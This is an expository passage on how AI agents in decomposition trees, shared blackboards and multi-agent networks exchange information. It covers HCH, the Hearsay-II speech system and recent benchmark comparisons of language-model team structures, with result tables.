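If the closest common ancestor of two workers is *d* levels above them, a message relayed between them takes 2*d* steps and passes through 2*d* − 1 other workers. A question and its answer take 4*d* steps, which is 20 when *d* is five, the same as for Fayol's two officials. Any worker on the way may also fail to pass the fact on. The last column below assumes that each of them recognises its importance and passes it on 90% of the time.

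| Levels up to the common ancestor | Steps | Workers in between | Chance that the fact arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 59% |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 39% |

The 90% figure is only an illustration, but even a careful chain of intermediaries loses a lot over several levels. Pointers stop intermediaries from rewording a message, but they don't make them more likely to pass it on.

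### Reflection, persistent workspaces and caching

Some of Ought's other mechanisms let workers learn things without receiving a message. One is reflection, a command that turns the tree of workspaces into data and returns a pointer to that data. A worker can then ask new workers questions about the tree, such as how much of the budget has gone to each kind of operation.

If the data includes the worker's ancestors, reflection can replace some communication. Ought's example is a worker that doesn't know which unit to use in its answer. Instead of asking its parent, it gives a subworker the pointer and asks which unit would be most useful in that context. It learns that the answer should be in square metres. The database worker could likewise look up what the parent had told the server and client workers, and find that the parent had promised them a "number". It would learn that the server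 worker had chosen integers only if the data also covered that worker's unfinished code.

Ought sees a circular problem here. Large computations are hard to understand because, as with other hard problems, no worker sees more than a small part. A tree that could reason well about its own workings could repair itself, but it may need to be able to make such repairs before it can reason that well.

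Persistent workspaces let workers revise answers. Normally a parent takes a child's answer and moves on. In the persistent version, every workspace stays open. Its answer starts as something like "I don't know", and workers improve it in small steps. When a worker changes an answer, the software marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning somebody should look at it again. When a worker rewords a question, the software marks the child's workspace as stale.

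This comes closest to a conversation between siblings. Say the database answer changes to include the letters. The parent's workspace becomes stale, and the worker who reviews it changes "number" to "a code that may start with a letter" in the server and client questions. Those workspaces then become stale, and other workers fix the code. The siblings have adjusted to each other even though every change went through the parent's workspace. This works because the reviewer notices that the change affects the wording of two other questions.

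The software also has to choose which stale workspace is edited next, because each worker sees only one. Ought suggests that going through all of them repeatedly might be enough in theory, but says the choice could greatly affect efficiency. It also leaves open how budgets should work.

Caching avoids repeated work. The software saves each answer with its question and returns it when another worker asks the same question. In the ten-level example with 20 distinct questions, a strict tree needed 2,046 calls. With a cache, workers would make 38 requests. Workers would answer 20 of them, and the software would return saved answers for the other 18.

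Pointers let the software reuse more cached work. If a worker decided what to do without opening a pointer, its decision applies whatever the pointer refers to, so the software can reuse it. For example, a worker counting a list might check that the list isn't empty, ask for the length of everything after the first item, and add one. The same steps work for every list that isn't empty, so the software needs to save them only once.

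A cache helps sibling workers only when they already know what to ask. It also misses matches between differently worded questions, such as "How fast is the city growing?" and "What is the annual increase in population?", though Ought suggests training software to recognise when two questions probably mean the same thing. A wrong answer in the cache reaches every branch that asks for it, whereas workers answering separately might have made different mistakes.

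### What a tree can compute in principle

With recursion and pointers, a tree can do any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough workers and time. Ought outlines an argument for this using a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time. Each worker does a single step, so it needs to see only one spot on the tape and have pointers to the spots on either side.

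A tree can therefore imitate a conversation between siblings. For the eight siblings above, a coordinating worker could keep notes for each sibling. For every message, it would give a new worker pointers to one sibling's notes and the messages that sibling had received, and ask what the sibling would say next and how its notes should change. Three rounds take 8 × 3 = 24 calls, and no sibling contacts another. The result should be about as good as the real conversation if the notes capture everything that matters in each sibling's work.

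Some researchers have compared the two forms of HCH using computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) analyzes which problems the trained model could solve with the right strategy from the human, assuming perfect training and treating the human as a program that finishes reasonably quickly. For weak HCH, the original proof covered the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extended this to problems that can take exponential time, meaning the time can multiply with each extra symbol in the question. Strong HCH covers every problem that a computer can solve.

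The gap comes from pointers, which let a worker use an object of any size by looking at a small part of it. In weak HCH, every message has to be short enough for the recipient to read. The proofs assume that nobody can tamper with the pointers. They also give only lower bounds, so weak HCH might be capable of more.

Some readers questioned how relevant such proofs are to real systems. One noted that the trained model might need an impossible amount of computing to solve these problems. Another found the proofs less convincing than earlier ones about debate between AI systems, because the newer proofs rely on imitating a computer step by step, which nobody expects a practical system to do. The database example is a small problem that either form of HCH could handle in principle. It is hard because the workers don't know about each other's choices. The proofs don't address this difficulty,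 because in them the human can follow whatever strategy the problem requires.

### Facts that the parent doesn't recognise

A parent that relays selectively has to judge which facts matter to which child. The database worker might mention the letters in the customer numbers in the middle of a 2,000-word report. They matter because the server worker decided to store the numbers as integers, but the parent may never have heard of that decision. The parent could easily ask the server worker whether letters would cause problems, but only after realising that they might.

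The parent can avoid this judgment by forwarding everything and letting the children decide what is relevant. Copying the messages takes 84,000 tokens, and sending pointers with short labels takes fewer. If the parent sends every child a list of labels such as "customer numbers may now start with a letter" and "fast index of surnames", the server worker will probably open the first, and the client worker will notice that somebody has already solved its search problem. This would even recover the lost help that no child knew to ask for, which follow-up questions alone could not do. However, the child who writes a label has to guess what others will care about, and a label such as "Database design, version 3" would not help them.

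### Christiano and his critics

Christiano said in 2016 that HCH had plenty of problems. He also distinguished two ways to approximate it with a learning algorithm. One trains the system to predict what a person would say after consulting it, and the other trains it to give answers that such a person would rate highly. His intuition was that the system trained on ratings could probably be as capable as the underlying algorithm allowed, but the one trained on prediction probably could not.

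He also guessed in 2018 that a ten-level tree with pointers could reach general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The user who had asked for the estimate, cousin_it, replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical worker would do all day at each level. Nobody answered. Pointers let a worker pass on far more notes about calculus than would fit in a message, but the recipient still has only a day to understand them.

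Another exchange that year followed *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano about whether his method would preserve an AI system's willingness to stay under its user's control. Christiano proposed a game in which critics name a task that seems hard to decompose and he suggests a decomposition. He said he had played it for some time and found it very hard to get stuck. His critic wanted to see a worked example first, at least one path from the top of a tree to the bottom.

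The critic also doubted that a tree could debug itself. A programmer who works on translation software can read a translated sentence, notice that it sounds wrong, and trace the error back through the program. Workers who see only fragments of the text cannot judge how the whole sentence sounds, so even if reflection gives them all the records they need to trace an error, they may not notice that there is one.

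Another critic raised a different worry about follow-up messages. Once training has made the model more capable than the person at the top, she may have no reason to divide the question, because she could ask one copy and keep sending it follow-ups until it finished the job. The model trained on her example would then have no division to learn from. The critic thought designers could tell her not to do this, but that they would then give up some capability for safety.

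## Can a shared workspace replace sibling messages?

Instead of relaying messages, a parent can give its children a shared store where each child writes down what it learns and any sibling can look it up. One classification in Tillmann (2025), *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, lists this "shared message pool" as one of four ways to connect language-model agents, alongside centralized, decentralized and layered structures.

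The idea of a shared workspace is much older than language models. Computer scientists call it a blackboard, after the image of experts standing around a board and adding what they can until they have solved the problem. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes an early and influential example, which researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built between 1973 and 1976.

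### Specialists around a board

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech is ambiguous at every level, so "tell Bob rings" can sound like "till Bob brings", and a listener needs to know about sounds, vocabulary and grammar to choose between them. The researchers put each kind of knowledge in a separate program, called a knowledge source. These programs communicated by reading the blackboard and writing on it instead of calling one another.

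The board's seven levels ran from sound measurements through segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases to the finished database query. Each entry was a hypothesis, for example that the word "by" occurs between 0.52 and 0.72 seconds into the recording, with a rating for how well it fitted the evidence.

Every specialist had a condition, which described the entries it could work on, and an action, which it performed on them. For example, a new syllable on the board triggered the program that looked up words containing that syllable. Any new or changed entry also triggered a program that rated it. Specialists declared in advance which kinds of change concerned them, so they didn't have to keep rereading the board.

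New entries could trigger far more actions than the computer had time to run. A scheduler therefore gave each waiting action a priority and always ran the one with the highest. It estimated how useful an action would be from the entries that triggered it, what the action was likely to write, and how good the competing hypotheses already were.

### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Erman and colleagues trace this question through the system. The recording lasts 2.25 seconds, and the ratings run from 0 to 100.

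1. One program divides the sound into segments, and another turns the segments into possible syllables.
2. A third program writes 90 possible words on the board. They include "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman", but not "any" or "Feigenbaum". The other 86 are wrong.
3. The next program joins neighbouring words into four short sequences. Two are correct: "are" at the start of the recording and "and Feldman" at the end.
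4. The grammar allows 292 words after "are". A checking program compares them with the sound and rejects 277. "Reddy" gets the best rating, 85, and "any" gets 65.
5. The scheduler doesn't pursue either word yet, and turns to "and Feldman". Of the 100 words that could come before it, 24 survive the check, and "Feigenbaum" is the best with 80. The scheduler then prefers this path to "are Reddy", partly because "Feigenbaum" is a much longer word and so accounts for more of the recording.
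6. "By" is already on the board from step 2, and a program adds it to the front of "Feigenbaum and Feldman".
7. "Any" is one of the words that could come before "by". It is already on the board from step 4, and so is the phrase "are any". The program joins the two halves into a complete sentence.

Hearsay-II then examined alternatives such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and accepted the sentence. In step 7, the search working backwards from the end used the word "any", which the search working forwards from the start had left on the board. If the searches had depended on a relay, somebody would have had to notice that the backward search could use "any", which had looked unpromising when the forward search found it. Such mergers happened in about half the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of them produced a correct phrase.

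### Performance

DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded Hearsay-II, wanted a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences. Hearsay-II had a 1,011-word vocabulary and misunderstood about two of 23 new sentences (9%). The test was small, and all 23 sentences came from one speaker.

The scheduler accounted for much of the success. In one experiment, the researchers compared the system with a version that ran all the waiting actions in every cycle. The scheduled version got at least one word wrong in 29% of sentences, compared with 48% for the unscheduled version, and used less than half the processing time.

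Another Carnegie-Mellon system, HARPY, did better on the same task, with an error rate of 5% and about a third of the computation. HARPY had no blackboard. Its designers combined the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules in advance into one network of 15,000 points, and the program searched for the path that best matched the sound. Erman and colleagues attribute HARPY's lead to a wider search, better rules for how neighbouring words run together, and more tuning, so the design was not the only difference. They accept that once people have a satisfactory method for a problem, building it in directly is often faster than letting programs work out each step on a blackboard. They expected the blackboard to be more useful for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve in a fixed order. A parent faces a similar choice, since it can settle the interfaces beforehand if it knows them and may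 need a shared workspace if it doesn't.

### Facts that nobody asked for

In HWIM, a speech system from the same research programme, components called one another directly, and the caller passed on the data it considered relevant. A parent in a strict tree does the same when it writes a question. With a blackboard, Erman and colleagues point out, a program can write a fact without knowing which program will use it, and can use a fact without knowing which program could have produced it.

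A shared workspace helps with the hardest part of the customer database example, the surname index that the client worker needed but didn't know existed. If the database worker lists everything it builds there, the client worker can find the index when it starts on the search function. The server worker would also find the note that customer numbers may start with a letter.

This works only if the first worker records the fact and the second one looks. Hearsay-II's specialists did both automatically. Their results were entries on the board, and the designers could decide beforehand which entries would trigger which program because every question consists of syllables, words and phrases. A parent with an unfamiliar problem can't write such precise conditions. Language models can partly make up for this by judging whether an entry in ordinary English matters to them, but they have to read it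 first.

How well a shared workspace works also depends on how soon workers see new entries. If the server worker checks the workspace only every three hours, it learns about the new number format as late as it would if workers reported to the parent every three hours, though the parent doesn't have to read anything. If the software alerts the worker as soon as the entry appears, the worker learns about the format as early as it would from a direct message.

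A workspace is less suitable for negotiation. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, who were building another speech system, argued that programs communicating only indirectly would miss "a large potential for mutual guidance". Their system never worked fully with a large vocabulary, so its results don't settle the matter. But when the database and server workers have to agree on a format, they need to answer each other's objections, and doing that on a shared board is a slow way of exchanging messages.

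### Clutter, conflicts and old entries

A shared workspace reduces the parent's work but not the children's. In the earlier example, eight siblings each write a 500-token message in each of three rounds. With direct messages, they read 84,000 tokens in total. If each sibling rereads the entire board after every round, it reads 4,000 tokens, then 8,000, then 12,000, for a total of 192,000 across all eight. If the board has sections and each sibling needs only a quarter of it, the total drops to 48,000. A hundred siblings rereading a board without sections would read 30 million tokens.

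Putting more on the board can also make the work worse. In an earlier version of Hearsay-II, programs at the higher levels responded immediately to promising syllables and words. The researchers found this harmful because the ratings at those levels were too unreliable to guide the search. They also tried to make specialists keep their intermediate calculations on the board, but the attempts either failed completely or slowed the system intolerably.

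Two workers can write contradictory entries in a shared workspace. If the server worker writes that customer numbers are integers and the database worker later changes this to text, the server worker may never notice. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system, avoided this problem by keeping rival hypotheses side by side with their ratings until one fitted into a better sentence. That suits questions of fact, such as which word somebody said, but the format of customer numbers is a decision that somebody has to make.

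Entries also go out of date. Hearsay-II linked each hypothesis to the ones it was based on, so a change to a word affected the ratings of the phrases that contained it. An ordinary shared document has no such links. If the database worker drops the letters and uses longer numbers, anyone who read the old entry may keep relying on it, and nobody knows who read it.

Finally, something has to decide who works next, which in Hearsay-II was the scheduler's job. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth later extended the design to planning, with a separate part of the board for decisions about how to use the system's resources. Barbara Hayes-Roth developed the idea into a blackboard architecture for control, published in 1985, in which the system reasons about its own next step the same way it reasons about the problem. Lalanda's *Two complementary patterns to build multi-expert systems* outlines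 a model of this type, with some specialists for the problem and others for control, a plan that describes how the system should behave, and a "meta-controller" that chooses what to run. Changing the strategy then means changing what is on the board, but the system spends part of its effort deciding what to do.

### Blackboards for language models

Several recent systems use a blackboard to coordinate language-model agents. *ARIADNE* (2026) applies one to competitive programming and distinguishes it from simple shared memory because the blackboard accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results that later steps build on.

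Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a system in which agents communicate only through a shared board. For each question, the system creates experts in the subject. It also has a planner, a critic that points out errors, a cleaner that deletes useless or redundant messages, a conflict-resolver that finds contradictions, and a decider that gives the final answer when the board contains enough information. In each round a control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and selects which agents act. Each selected agent reads the whole board and adds to it. When the conflict-resolver finds a contradiction, the agents involved can discuss it in a private space and then write new messages on the public board. The agents need no memories of their own because their messages are stored on the board.

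In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose answers lie in a large collection of data files. They divided the files among helper agents and added one helper that searches the web. The main agent posts a request on a shared board without naming a recipient, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers responded, and together they covered all the files needed. The researchers compared this system with others, including one in which the main agent assigned tasks to named helpers and one that retrieved the five files that seemed most relevant.

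| Blackboard system | Task | Compared with | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang | Six sets of knowledge, reasoning and maths questions | ChatEval, in which agents debate | 81.7% against 80.6% | 13% fewer tokens on one maths set |
| Han and Zhang | The same | One model reasoning step by step | 81.7% against 80.1% | Not compared |
| Salemi and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three sets of data-science questions | Main agent assigns the tasks | 28.5% against 24.0% | 1.8 times as much |
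| Salemi and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | Retrieving five files | 28.5% against 18.5% | 2.3 times as much |

Han and Zhang's gains are small, and their questions don't test the main advantage of a blackboard, because every agent sees the whole question and none starts with a fact that the others lack. On some tasks, the choice of model made more difference than the blackboard did. On the same maths set, their system scored 72.8% with a mix of Llama and Qwen and 78.6% with only Qwen. Qwen without the system scored 76.4%.

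The most useful results come from removing parts of the system. Without the control unit, agents decided for themselves whether to respond, and the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens but scored almost the same. When the cleaner only marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, the system answered nine fewer of 1,140 general knowledge questions correctly, and eight fewer of 500 maths problems. Those differences could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect if clutter distracts the agents.

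Salemi and colleagues found larger gains on a task closer to the case of scattered facts. The board helped most where the main agent was least likely to know what each helper had. On astronomy questions, where the collection had 1,556 files, the score rose from 8.5% with assigned tasks to 18.0% with the board. All the systems took about the same time per question. But each correct answer cost roughly one and a half times as much with the board as with assigned tasks, and part of the gain may come from letting more helpers read every request.

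This system does not replace sibling messages, however. The helpers write their answers on a second board that only the main agent can read, because the researchers wanted to prevent the helpers from influencing one another. It is still a strict tree, with a better way for a parent to find out which child can answer. The main agent has to know what to ask for, so this design would not have told the client worker about the surname index. Its advantage is that the helpers' answers remain independent. (Chains, hubs and open networks of language-model agents differ in this respect too.)

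A shared task list is a much simpler workspace, with little more than who is doing what. Sarkar's record for coding agents was a list of this kind, and it eliminated duplicated tasks. From such a list, the client worker would learn that somebody was building the database, but would learn about the surname index only if the database worker had made it a separate task or logged it.

### What the parent still has to do

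A parent that sets up a workspace no longer has to pass on every message, but it has to organise the workspace. For the customer program, it could create sections for data formats, shared functions, and open questions. The client worker would then read the functions section before writing its own search or check for valid customer numbers. As with any other division of the problem, a fact that belongs in no section, or in two, is easy to miss.

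A shared workspace also needs rules about writing. Each entry could have one owner. For example, only the database worker could change the format of customer numbers, but the others could add objections underneath. Each entry should list its author, its version and the entries it depends on, so that when the format changes, the software can alert the workers whose entries relied on the old one. If two workers still disagree, the parent has to choose.

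Someone also has to keep the workspace short. A cleaner can delete repetitions, and a worker can summarise each section as it grows. Either step can lose details, so the original entries should stay in an archive, with links from the summary. The archive also lets anyone check later what the workers told one another.

Finally, the parent has to decide when its children read the workspace. A worker in weak HCH that reads it only at the start will miss whatever its siblings write later, so the parent must either start another worker when an important entry changes or let its workers look again before they answer. Both arrangements depend on the parent knowing which changes are important, unless the software alerts every worker to every change.

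## How do language-model agents perform when wired as trees, hubs and open networks?

Relays, shared workspaces and direct messages all use tokens, so the question for a parent agent is which of them improve the answer enough to justify the tokens. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this much as Leavitt did with his MIT students, by giving the same problems to the same kind of agents and changing who may write to whom.

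### Building a fair comparison

In these experiments, each agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and record of what it has read. In a hub, the other agents exchange messages only with one coordinating agent, which makes the hub a decomposition tree with a single level below the root. In an open network, any two agents may exchange messages. Software delivers the messages, so the agents can't break the rules about who may message whom, as Leavitt's graduate students did when they pulled down the partitions.

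Changing which agents can communicate usually changes other things too. Agents that talk more also use more tokens, and bigger teams make more attempts. Suppose one agent solves half of a set of tasks. If three copies try every task separately, and their failures are unrelated, at least one copy succeeds on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the tasks. Anyone who can recognise a correct answer would then get a far better result from the three copies, even though they never communicated. If an experiment gave the single agent only one attempt, researchers would mistake this gain for a benefit of teamwork.

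A fair experiment gives every arrangement the same total budget. It compares the teams with a single agent that can use the whole budget and with a team whose members never communicate. If a team beats the one that doesn't communicate, communication probably helped, but using a team is justified only if it also beats the single agent.

### One agent against four kinds of team

The broadest comparison of this kind comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. These researchers at Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and gave every arrangement the same tools and task instructions. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

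- In the silent team, three agents worked separately, and software joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In the hub, a coordinator divided the work among three agents and read their results, for up to five rounds.
- In the open network, three agents debated for three rounds and then settled on an answer.
- The hybrid was a hub whose workers could also write to each other to a limited extent.

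The hub and the hybrid differ mainly in the links between siblings, so comparing them comes close to testing what a strict tree loses. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on four of the benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Silent team | Hub | Hub with sibling links | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
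| Fixing reported software faults | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 34.6 | 33.2 |

Sibling links made a clear difference only in Minecraft, where they raised the hub's score from 28.2% to 34.6%. But a single agent solved 56.8% of those tasks, so the links only reduced the damage done by having a team. Over all six benchmarks, the hub solved 46.3% of tasks and the hybrid 45.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The hybrid needed 60% more turns of reasoning to get there. (Elsewhere in the paper, the hybrid's score on office work is 21%, which doesn't fit the other figures. If that number is right, the links did serious harm there.)

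The open network, which has no coordinator, did slightly better than the hub at office work. It also scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions whose answers are scattered over many web pages, with 34.7% against 31.8% for a single agent. The hub did no better than the single agent on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, the hub solved 27.8% of the tasks and a single agent solved 34.4%.

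Kim and colleagues tried to match the budgets, but the teams seem to have used more tokens. The single agent solved 46.6% of tasks overall, almost the same as the hub, but had about three times as many successes per token, so the hub must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest that teams used more, since a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent's wins are therefore more convincing than the teams' wins.

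The largest gain was on financial analysis, where the hub scored 28 points more than a single agent. The silent team scored about 20 points more than a single agent, so about 70% of the hub's advantage was available without any communication. This may be because three reports joined together cover more of what the graders look for.

Larger teams did not fix these problems. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on the web questions, using two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger model's open network did best with fewer. From the trend in their data, they estimate that a team of six would need 69 turns and a team of ten 157, while a single agent needs about seven.

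### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The records of individual runs show why financial analysis and Minecraft gave such different results. When agents judge the effects of a merger, one worker can read news and regulatory announcements, another can search company filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. None of them has to wait for the others, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent that went through the same sources one at a time tended to search too narrowly.

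To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the right places, and crafts the wall. A coordinator with three workers told one to look up the recipe, another to check which materials were available, and the third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the materials. The team used its budget on messages describing what a single agent could see for itself.

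A task can also limit how much time a team saves. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speedup from *s* processors when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a job can run in parallel, five workers can finish it at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/5) = 3.6 times as fast as one. The limit is 1.7 times if half the job can run in parallel, and 1.2 times if a fifth can. If half the job must run in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than twice as fast as one.

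*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents follow this law. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in teams of one to five. Each programming job had 20 subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 were interdependent in the most sequential version. The researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand to remove the problem of coordination.

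Teams sped up jobs more when the work was more parallel, as the law predicts. The typical speedup was about 2.2 times on the most parallel jobs, significantly below the law's limit, and adding agents made almost no difference on the most sequential ones. Claude came closest to the limit, and the other two models accounted for most of the shortfall.

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. They ran into conflicts over shared files, overhead from extra messages, and delays caused by slow members. These problems are familiar in networks of computers, and Mieczkowski and colleagues expect hubs and open networks to suffer from different ones. A hub sends few messages and lets one agent control the shared files, but a single slow worker can delay everyone. In an open network, another agent can take over the slow worker's job, but agents are more likely to overwrite one another's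 changes.

Amdahl's law is about time, but Kim and colleagues measured success. On a sequential job, a team could in principle match a single agent's accuracy without being any faster. In Minecraft, dividing the work also made the teams much less accurate. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that keeping track of the rules and the state of the game used up most of the budget, and messages took the rest.

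### Talking before acting

Many tasks also limit a team's time, and agents do not act while they talk. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) put teams of three and six agents in a computer game where players gather resources and make tools. Wood and tools give access to stone, then coal, iron and diamond. Better resources earn more points but require the right tools and sometimes several players acting together. The game ended after a fixed number of moves or a fixed amount of real time, whichever came first.

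In one arrangement, the agents sent no messages. In another, a leader coordinated the rest, and in the third, the agents spoke in a fixed order before any of them acted. The table shows the average score over five runs.

| Team | No messages | Leader and workers | Speaking in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini agents | 147 | 39 | 29 |
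| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Three Llama 4 Scout agents | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Six Llama 4 Scout agents | 33 | 51 | 20 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model, did best when its copies didn't talk, partly because talking took time. Three silent agents made about 100 moves before the game ended, compared with 68 for the team with a leader and 54 for the team that spoke in order. But the silent team also scored about twice as many points per move as either of the others, so lost time explains only part of the gap. Agents that spoke later tended to follow the ones before them and were slower to try for better resources, much like the workers in Lazer and Friedman's simulation who copied a good solution too early.

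A leader helped only the two weaker models, and only in teams of six. The leader also had to be competent. When GPT-5.4-mini led a team, it sometimes sent workers to collect things they had no tools to collect, and the workers followed its instructions.

The results vary a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 406 for the score of 809 and 174 for the score of 267. The experiment also did not test an agent working alone, so it shows how messages affected a team but not whether a team was needed. The agents could all see their part of the same world, so a silent agent was less isolated than a worker in a strict tree.

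Messages did prevent some mistakes. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents that talked were less likely to try to collect something without the required materials or tools. Yang and colleagues therefore built a system that checks agents' plans before they act and lets them talk only when it predicts a plan will fail. It then opens a temporary channel between the agents concerned, rather like authorising a gangplank for one problem. They report that the system improved success in both of the games they tested, but agents sent more messages and spent more time deciding. The system is given the conditions each task has to meet, though, and a parent with a new kind of problem would not have them in advance.

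### How mistakes spread

A hub gives one agent the chance to catch mistakes before they reach the answer. Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate how much coordination failures multiplied errors relative to a single agent. Their estimates were 17.2 times for the silent team, 7.8 for the open network, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the hub.

These figures measure extra work caused by errors along the way. The silent team failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, not 17. Kim and colleagues also found that their error measure did not predict success after they accounted for other differences between the teams.

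Their breakdown by type of mistake is more useful for thinking about siblings.

| Type of mistake | Silent team | Hub | Hub with sibling links | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something established earlier | 24.1% | 8.3% | Not reported | 11.2% |
| Contradicting oneself | 16.8% | 9.1% | Not reported | 11.5% |
| Accumulated errors in calculation | 23.2% | 18.3% | 26.4% | 18.3% |
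| Misunderstandings and clashes between agents | 0% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 3.2% |

The first row is the surprising one, because lost facts are the main thing one would expect direct messages to prevent. The open network lost fewer facts than the silent team, but the hub lost fewer still. In these tasks, a coordinator that read everything seems to have protected facts better than three agents reading one another's work. Reading everything would be harder with a hundred workers than with the three it had here.

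The last row shows the main risk of adding sibling links to a hub. In the hybrid, the coordinator's instructions to a worker can conflict with messages from its siblings. Employees with two bosses have the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues blame the complexity of the hybrid's rules, so simpler rules might do better.

Mistakes can also spread by making agents agree. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, asked panels of agents questions on trivia, common misconceptions, expert knowledge, school mathematics and general reasoning. The agents used four small open models and five styles of prompt. Each panel's answer was the one that most of its members gave, and the researchers compared five patterns:

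- Independent agents never saw one another's answers.
- In a debate, everybody answered, read all the other answers and answered again.
- In a chain, each agent saw the answers of everyone before it.
- In a hub, one agent saw the answers of all the others.
- In a tree, eight agents answered alone, four agents each saw two of those answers, two each saw two of the next answers, and one agent at the top saw the last two.

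Huang and colleagues measured the correlation between two agents' correctness on the same questions. It was 0.35 for a typical pair of independent agents, even if they used different models, and communication raised it.

| Pattern | Increase in correlation | Average change in each agent's accuracy | Gap between vote share and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | – | – | 18.0 points |
| Hub | 0.01 | +0.1 points | 17.6 points |
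| Tree | 0.07 | +1.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Debate | 0.12 | +4.7 points | 14.6 points |
| Chain | 0.18 | +3.6 points | 19.5 points |

The third column shows the average change across the five sets of questions. Debate raised these small models' accuracy on every set, but it also made their errors more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

The last column gives the average gap between the share of agents that agree on an answer and how often that answer is right. Ideally, an answer given by 80% of the agents would be right about 80% of the time. Chains had the largest gap overall, and on questions about common misconceptions their agreement greatly overstated their accuracy because later agents repeated earlier mistakes. Independent panels also had large gaps, often because agreement understated accuracy. If six of 15 agents give one answer and the other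 nine give nine different ones, only 40% agree, but the six are probably right because wrong answers tend to scatter. The gaps vary so much between sets of questions that the ranking of the patterns is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also counted the agents that answered correctly alone but wrongly after communicating. On the misconception questions, the share was 32% in chains, 31% in trees and 23% in hubs. All but one of the agents in a hub see nobody else's answer, so most of that 23% must come from the ordinary randomness of asking a model the same question twice. The harm from communication in chains and trees is therefore nearer to eight or nine points than to 30.

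The researchers trained a program to correct a panel's confidence by comparing the panel's answers with those the same agents gave when they couldn't communicate. The program reduced the average gap from 18.0 points to 5.6, and to 6.6 for patterns that were not in its training data. But it requires running every question a second time without communication, as well as many earlier questions with known answers.

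### Facts that only a neighbour has

Most of these tasks don't test the case where sibling links should matter most. Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools, so a worker could often look up what its sibling had found. Exam questions also have no equivalent of the surname index that one worker had built and another didn't know about.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Each agent knew only the names of its neighbours and could write only to them, so agents had to learn about the rest of the network from one another. The networks had 4, 8 or 16 agents and were of three kinds: some had many tight clusters, some had a few very well-connected members, and some linked nearby points on a map. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gave an answer, and the team succeeded only if all the answers fitted together.

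| What the agents had to do | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% |
| Choose exactly one leader | 96% | 89% |
| Join groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one | 58% | 62% |
| Pair up until no two unpaired neighbours remain | 55% | 75% |
| Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 40% | 73% |

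Agents agreed easily but found it much harder to divide up roles. The agreement task overstates their ability to coordinate, because identical copies might all choose 1 without exchanging a message. The last three tasks are more like real coordination, since each agent's right answer depends on what its neighbours decide, and their answers depend on other neighbours. Software workers choosing formats for shared data face a similar problem. The weaker models did far worse, with GPT-4.1 mini solving 5% of the grouping problems.

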